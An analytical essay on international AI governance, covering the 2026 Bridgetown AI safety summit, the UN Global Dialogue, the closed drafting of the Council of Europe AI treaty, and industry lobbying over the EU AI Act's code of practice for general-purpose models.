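On 23 November 2026, before the second Dialogue, Guterres and the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, held a one-day Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. The UN and the Barbadian government co-hosted it, and some participants joined online. In *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, a report for China's state news agency Xinhua, Tan (2026) writes that the UN had expected about 150 people, but more than 250 took part, from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society.

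The guest list included both the usual participants in UN meetings and those of the safety summits. Before the meeting, the organisers said they expected ministers from Norway and Finland, heads of safety institutes, members of the scientific panel, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. They left military uses of AI off the agenda and did not plan a negotiated outcome.

At the close, Guterres called on member states to begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would include shared safety measures, common testing approaches, transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and support for countries to implement these measures. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted member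 states to develop the framework within a year and back it with credible, independent oversight.

In Bridgetown, governments did not adopt the framework or the deadline that Guterres proposed. Gill had told reporters three days earlier that the framework was "not a treaty, it's not regulation", but something countries could use to build their own safety institutions. It will be possible to check whether the deadline is met, but it is addressed to all member states together, so no particular government will have broken a promise if it is missed. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor may have other priorities.

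The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Although the summit was about safety, its clearest request was for governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Mottley said that participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, and had proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. The reports mention no sums of money and no list of governments that committed to pay.

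Mottley agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off an AI company's models in an emergency, and said it had to be "a condition of the sale". She also agreed that a laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. Both proposals are more specific than anything in the Geneva summary, and a government could write them into a contract. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, has little bargaining power to insist on them alone, which is a fair argument for negotiating them jointly.

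### The only forum open to every state

Defenders of the UN process point first to its broad membership. At the February meeting in New York, the UN was described as "the only forum where all countries have an equal seat". Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. That cannot be literally true, because it would leave at most 82 UN members with earlier experience, and more than 90 countries had signed the New Delhi declaration five months before Geneva. He may have meant initiatives like the seven the advisory body counted, which left out a similar number of countries. His basic point still holds, because many of the governments at Geneva had not been invited to Bletchley Park or Seoul.

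Membership also gives the UN some power over the agenda. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) called the new bodies "mostly powerless" but said they could set important global agendas if governments used them well. The scientific panel may already be doing so. Participants in a Brookings discussion said the panel's report had extended the UN's work on AI beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Several saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance.

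Critics say that talks open to all countries postpone commitments, and the UN's timeline lends this some support. The advisory body began in October 2023, the General Assembly created the Dialogue in August 2025, and the Dialogue first met in July 2026. Its co-chairs will seek "common understandings" in 2027, about four years after the advisory body began, and the result will feed into another review. By contrast, companies at the Seoul summit promised to publish safety frameworks within nine months, though several missed the deadline.

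It is less clear that the UN caused the delay. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, argues that the inclusiveness that makes the Dialogue legitimate also makes it hard to agree on more than the lowest common denominator. The four-state model gives the same result. But more willing states can still go further in the meantime. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland for the control of frontier models, and 18 leaders had signed the Paris Call. A universal forum would delay these efforts only if governments used it as an excuse to stay out of them, and there is no good evidence yet that they do.

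A more serious obstacle is that the United States, which has the most powerful AI industry, rejects the project. In September 2025 it openly opposed global AI governance at the UN Security Council, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. It still sent officials to Geneva and, by the UN's account, planned to send one to Bridgetown. Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the General Assembly could achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific matters, such as how to respond to incidents with openly released models. The two governments could settle such matters between themselves, and the other 191 member states would then have to live with the result.

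Access to AI is a more promising subject for the Dialogue. The EJIL: Talk! article suggests that the Dialogue could deliver commitments on access, because nearly all governments want them and they fit the UN's work on development. The Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building that Guterres has proposed could be a test, since outsiders could easily compare what each donor pledged with what it paid.

The Dialogue has little time to show results. The Assembly has set locations for only two meetings, in Geneva and New York, and will consider during the 2027 review whether to continue the Dialogue. In the Brookings discussion, some participants noted that the panel's three-year term will outlast the Dialogue's present mandate. If governments let the Dialogue lapse, the panel would keep writing annual reports without the meeting at which it is supposed to present them.

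## Closed drafting in Europe: the Council of Europe's AI treaty and the EU's code of practice

Two European processes aimed for firmer commitments than the summary of the UN Dialogue. The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, negotiated a treaty on AI between 2022 and 2024. Governments drafted it in a group that excluded companies and campaigners. The European Commission then organised the drafting of a code of practice to help companies comply with the EU's 2024 AI Act. Nearly 1,000 participants could comment on the code, but critics say a few large companies had better access to the people writing it.

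### A drafting group for states only

The treaty talks began fairly openly. From 2019 to 2021 a preparatory committee worked out what a legal framework should contain, and civil society observers attended all its meetings for two years and suggested wording, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy*. A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, took over in 2022.

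The committee's own record dates the closing of the talks to September 2022, four months before the January 2023 date in press reports. The Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting* (2023) records that the committee that month set up a drafting group of "potential Parties", meaning the EU and the governments that might join the treaty. The group was to report to the plenary, where observers could still speak.

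The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business observer, gives a different account. According to its *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the United States proposed the group with support from Canada and Britain, and the committee never formally approved it, although the minutes presented it as approved. *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, quotes the news site Euractiv. The United States reportedly wanted to keep countries' positions from becoming public, and anonymous sources said it had pressed the secretariat, which wanted an American signature on the treaty.

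Six observer groups, among them AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association, protested in a letter to Schneider and asked to join the drafting group or at least to watch it. Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023) records that four member states' delegations spoke in favour of closer observation at the January meeting. ICC names Slovenia and Austria among the sympathetic states, and says that the others agreed unanimously to keep the group closed after Britain and the EU suggested it. The United States may have been the first to ask for closed drafting, but the governments had a chance to open the group in January and, with the EU's support, declined.

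Schneider offered the observers a procedure instead. The plenary would meet before and after every session of the drafting group. Observers could propose wording beforehand, would receive the group's text and the reasons for it within a few days, and could comment again until the next plenary. The procedure formally resembles an IETF design team, but an IETF chair has to address an outsider's objection, while in Strasbourg only governments could vote on the text.

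The procedure also depended on frequent plenaries. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) reported that, as of June 2023, the plan was for four or five informal drafting meetings and a single plenary in late October. The committee held further plenaries in December and January. Observers complained in July that the negotiating states had excluded them from the drafting (ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards*).

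### What changed, and when

The drafts make it possible to date the changes. Schneider wrote the first, the "zero draft", in June 2022 and marked it restricted, but Statewatch published it. He revised it in January 2023 after comments from governments and observers, and the closed group then worked through the revision.

| Provision | June 2022 | January 2023 | July 2023 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
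| Private companies | Covered, like public bodies | Covered, like public bodies | Covered by general wording that names neither | Each party chooses how to deal with their risks |
| National security | May limit people's procedural rights | Not named; a "legitimate public interest" may limit procedural rights | May limit any of the principles, where national law already allows it | Parties need not apply the treaty to it |
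| A person's right to have a human review an AI decision | Yes | Yes | No, only "procedural guarantees" | No, only "procedural guarantees" |
| Banned uses | Social scoring for access to essential services; emotion recognition by public authorities | No article on banned uses | Parties must have a way to ban some uses | Parties must "assess the need" for a ban |

Article 4 of the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) covers AI systems whether public or private actors are responsible for them, contrary to Statewatch's claim that the draft applied only to the public sector. Article 4 also excludes national defence, but the Council's founding statute already puts defence outside its remit, so the exclusion was not a concession won in private.

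The named bans also disappeared before the closed group discussed any substance. They are missing from Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated five days before the January meeting, where the group discussed only the final clauses. Observers had been able to comment on that text and had been heard, but they still lost the provision, though not necessarily because anybody disliked it. Some delegations had asked in September how the treaty would distinguish significant risks from unacceptable ones, and Schneider may have concluded that a list of bans would not survive.

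The right to human review was in the January draft but was gone by July, after the closed group's first reading. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention* (2023) marks the new article as a proposal by the chair that the committee had not yet discussed. Someone may have objected during the first reading, or Schneider, the chair, may have anticipated an objection. The draft does not name an objector, and no observers were present.

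On companies, the July draft was still broad. The dispute over them came into the open in December, when the committee decided to publish its text with the rival versions side by side. Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has three options:

| Option | Public authorities | Private companies |
|---|---|---|
| A | Treaty applies | Treaty applies equally |
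| B | Treaty applies | Each government takes "appropriate steps" |
| C | Treaty applies, and governments must ensure compliance | Treaty applies, but governments address the risks "progressively" |

It also has four versions of the national security clause. No option carries the name of the government behind it.

The treaty that opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024) comes closest to option B. It applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each party must also address the risks from other companies' AI "in a manner conforming with the object and purpose of this Convention", either by applying the treaty's principles to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it will do.

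The final clause is weaker than the zero draft but stronger than what the United States had asked for. In June 2023 the United States proposed that a government "may" declare how far the treaty would apply beyond its own use of AI, so a government that declared nothing would have no obligations regarding its companies. The final clause gives every party some obligation regarding its companies and requires it to say what it will do.

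The national security exception, by contrast, became wider, because the December options mostly referred to "essential" security interests and the final text drops the adjective. But it keeps the condition that security activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The final text also omits the December draft's articles on protecting health and whistleblowers.

### Did the closed room weaken the treaty?

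There is decent evidence that the scope would have been weakened even without the secrecy. Campaigners tended to treat the two as linked, understandably, since the same government reportedly asked for both.

Some delegations were already willing to argue in front of observers, at a plenary in September 2022, that the treaty should focus mainly on the public sector. The American position soon became public despite the closed drafting. Euractiv reported in June 2023 that Britain, Canada and Israel supported it, and when the talks stalled the following January, the United States and its allies threatened not to sign a treaty that covered companies (Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024)). That same week, an American industry letter urged the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, to keep binding standards for private industry out of the treaty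 (SIIA's *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024)). With this kind of lobbying at home, an audience in Strasbourg would probably have made the Americans more rigid, which is the posturing Stasavage's model predicts.

The United States could not formally block anything. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* points out that the United States, Canada and Japan were non-voting observers. Their influence came from the option of staying out of the treaty. The members could have adopted a strict text without them, much as States 60 and 80 could in the four-state model. Britain complicates this account because it was a full member that sided with the United States. The Council's parliamentary assembly, PACE, had always held that the treaty should cover private actors.

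Some of the dilution came from the European Commission rather than Washington. The Commission wanted the treaty to match the AI Act, which led to exceptions for national security, defence and law enforcement that were much broader than the Act's own, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations*. The Commission also had its own reasons to prefer negotiating in private. The AI Act was unfinished until late 2023, and in August 2022 the Commission had told EU governments to stop taking part in the treaty talks until it had a mandate.

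The weaker clause on companies therefore seems to have resulted from the effort to secure American participation rather than from secrecy. Vladislava Stoyanova, a law scholar at Lund University, also attributes the way the treaty covers public and private actors to the setting in which governments negotiated it (Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Secrecy is harder to rule out as a cause in the case of the provisions on human review, health and whistleblowers. No government publicly made their removal a condition of signing, and a government that wanted them out never had to explain why to the observers who wanted them in.

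Hagemann and Franchino's work on the EU Council suggests that governments bluff more when no record exposes them, so a committee that met in public might have treated the American threat as a bluff and refused to give in. But newspapers had reported the threat, so it was not much of a secret, and the Americans had plenty of reason to mean it.

### One ratification in two years

The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed the treaty on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 20 states and the EU as signatories as of 23 October 2026. Fifteen of the states are Council of Europe members, and the other five are the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay.

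Only the EU has ratified the treaty, which it did on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to take effect. The concession on companies secured an American signature, but the treaty does not yet bind the United States or any other signatory.

The clause leaves parties much discretion over how they treat companies, and the three that have declared their approach made different choices. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to private actors in full, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" but did not list them. The remaining 18 do not have to declare their approach until they ratify.

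Strict governments lost little by the compromise, since they can do what Norway did. A European party can also regulate an American company that sells AI in Europe whether or not Washington has signed. People in countries like Ukraine lose more, because their governments might have accepted the strict version if it had been the only one on offer. The declarations are public, and each party must report within two years of joining on what it has done. Once the treaty has parties, this will make compliance easier to check than it is for any of the summit declarations.

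### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, and further duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act sets out these duties in general terms and leaves the detail to a code of practice. Companies that follow the code can more easily show that they obey the law.

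Drafting of the code began in September 2024. The Commission's AI Office organised the process, but 13 independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the text. They led four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, risk reduction, and companies' internal governance. About 1,000 participants gave feedback through plenaries and workshops, Euronews (2025) reports, and governments and international observers also took part. The experts released three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, collecting comments on each before writing the next, and published the final code in July, three weeks before the Act's duties took effect.

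Unlike negotiations in Strasbourg or at the UN, the drafting of the EU's code of practice did not require consensus. None of the 1,000 participants could block the experts' text. They could only try to persuade the experts, so it mattered a great deal who got to speak to them and for how long.

The model providers had separate workshops with the chairs. In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published an investigation, drawing on interviews and lobby papers, which concluded that technology companies had "structural advantages" and had weakened the rules. The groups named Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. That June they announced a complaint to the EU Ombudsman alleging conflicts of interest at the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting (Kroet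 (2025), *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

The AI Act gives the Commission a reasonable defence for meeting model providers separately. It lets the AI Office invite them to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and other companies "may support the process". Providers also have information that the drafters need. An expert who wants to know whether a test is feasible two weeks before a release has to ask someone who releases models, just as the Codex committee on additives had to ask manufacturers about doses. These reasons justify separate meetings on technical questions, but not keeping quiet about what the companies asked for there.

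Lobbying through the other channels was blunt. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper filed in the German parliament's lobby register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". The US Mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to object.

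### The list of systemic risks

The clearest change between drafts was in which risks companies had to assess. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The third draft had one list of risks that companies had to assess and another that was optional, and it put discrimination and threats to privacy on the optional list. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, criticized this in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025).

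CDT attributed the change to a narrow reading of the Act, in which a risk is systemic only if a model's most advanced capabilities cause it. On that reading, the risk that a model helps design a pathogen qualifies, but the risk that it marks down job applicants with foreign names may not, because a much weaker model can do the same. This reading is coherent, but the critics' best argument against it was that the Act's preamble mentions bias and discrimination among the risks.

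The *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (5Rights Foundation, 2025) cited the international scientific report commissioned at Bletchley, which lists biased outputs and privacy violations among harms that are "already well established". Members of the European Parliament, some of whom had negotiated the AI Act, urged the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, to reject, if necessary, any code that failed to protect fundamental rights and democracy (ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025)).

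The protest did not restore the item. The final code names four risks that every company with a systemic-risk model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also go through a process to identify other risks, in which they should consider threats to fundamental rights, among other things. This gives those threats slightly more weight than an optional list would, but much less than the four required risks have.

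The order of events fits the idea that the companies' access caused this. Meta attacked the second draft in early 2025, and the third, in March, was narrower. But the experts also had comments from hundreds of organisations by then, and legal doubts about the Act's definition would have troubled them without any lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory's evidence that companies had more meetings is stronger than its evidence that a meeting changed any particular sentence. The Codex attendance studies had the same limitation.

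The companies did not get everything they wanted. The final code requires them to have outside evaluators test a systemic-risk model unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Both exceptions are loopholes, especially the second, since the field has few evaluators. But a company has to justify using them, whereas the Paris Call of 2026 asks its signatories to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate".

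### Who signed the code

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI were among the companies that signed the code in the summer of 2025. Meta refused in July, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. American companies had supposedly shaped the text, so the reluctance of these two suggests that the companies' interests differed or that access got them less than they wanted.

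Refusing to sign the voluntary code has limited value for a company, because the Act still binds it. The Commission promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty (Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*), while Meta has to prove its compliance some other way. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Act carries penalties. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duties took effect on 2 August 2025 and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

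Promises under the code can therefore be checked more rigorously than most in the field, but mainly by the regulator. The AI Office can ask to see a company's risk assessment, while campaign groups and universities usually cannot.

### The months without a draft

The EU code's process combined private access with published drafts. The treaty's negotiators drafted in private but also published drafts, so the two processes differ in other ways. Global Partners Digital (2023), an observer in the treaty talks, was working from the revised zero draft by April of that year, and the July and December texts followed.

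| | Treaty | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the pen | The chair and secretariat, then a closed group of governments | 13 independent experts |
| Who had the better access | Governments that might join | Large model providers, according to critics |
| What outsiders could do | Speak in plenaries and send wording | Attend plenaries and workshops and comment on each draft |
| Last public draft | December 2023 | March 2025 |
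| Final text | Agreed in March 2024 | Published in July 2025 |
| Who can accept it | Governments | Model providers |
| In effect by late 2026 | No | Yes |

Both processes stopped publishing drafts in their final months. The governments negotiating the treaty spent about three months choosing among the published options on companies and national security, and the text they agreed on was still not public when they finished (Lamont (2024), in *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty*). The experts drafting the code worked for four months after their third draft. In late June 2025, during that gap, Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given privileged access to a small number of leading American companies.

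Campaigners objected to earlier drafts but could not comment on the final versions. Publishing a fourth draft of the code, or the March text of the treaty with two weeks for comments, would have taken little time. The treaty's negotiators would reply that deals reopened in public tend to collapse, and they may well have been right, since the Americans were threatening to leave the Strasbourg talks. The Commission's experts did not have that excuse, because they could finish the code without anyone's signature.
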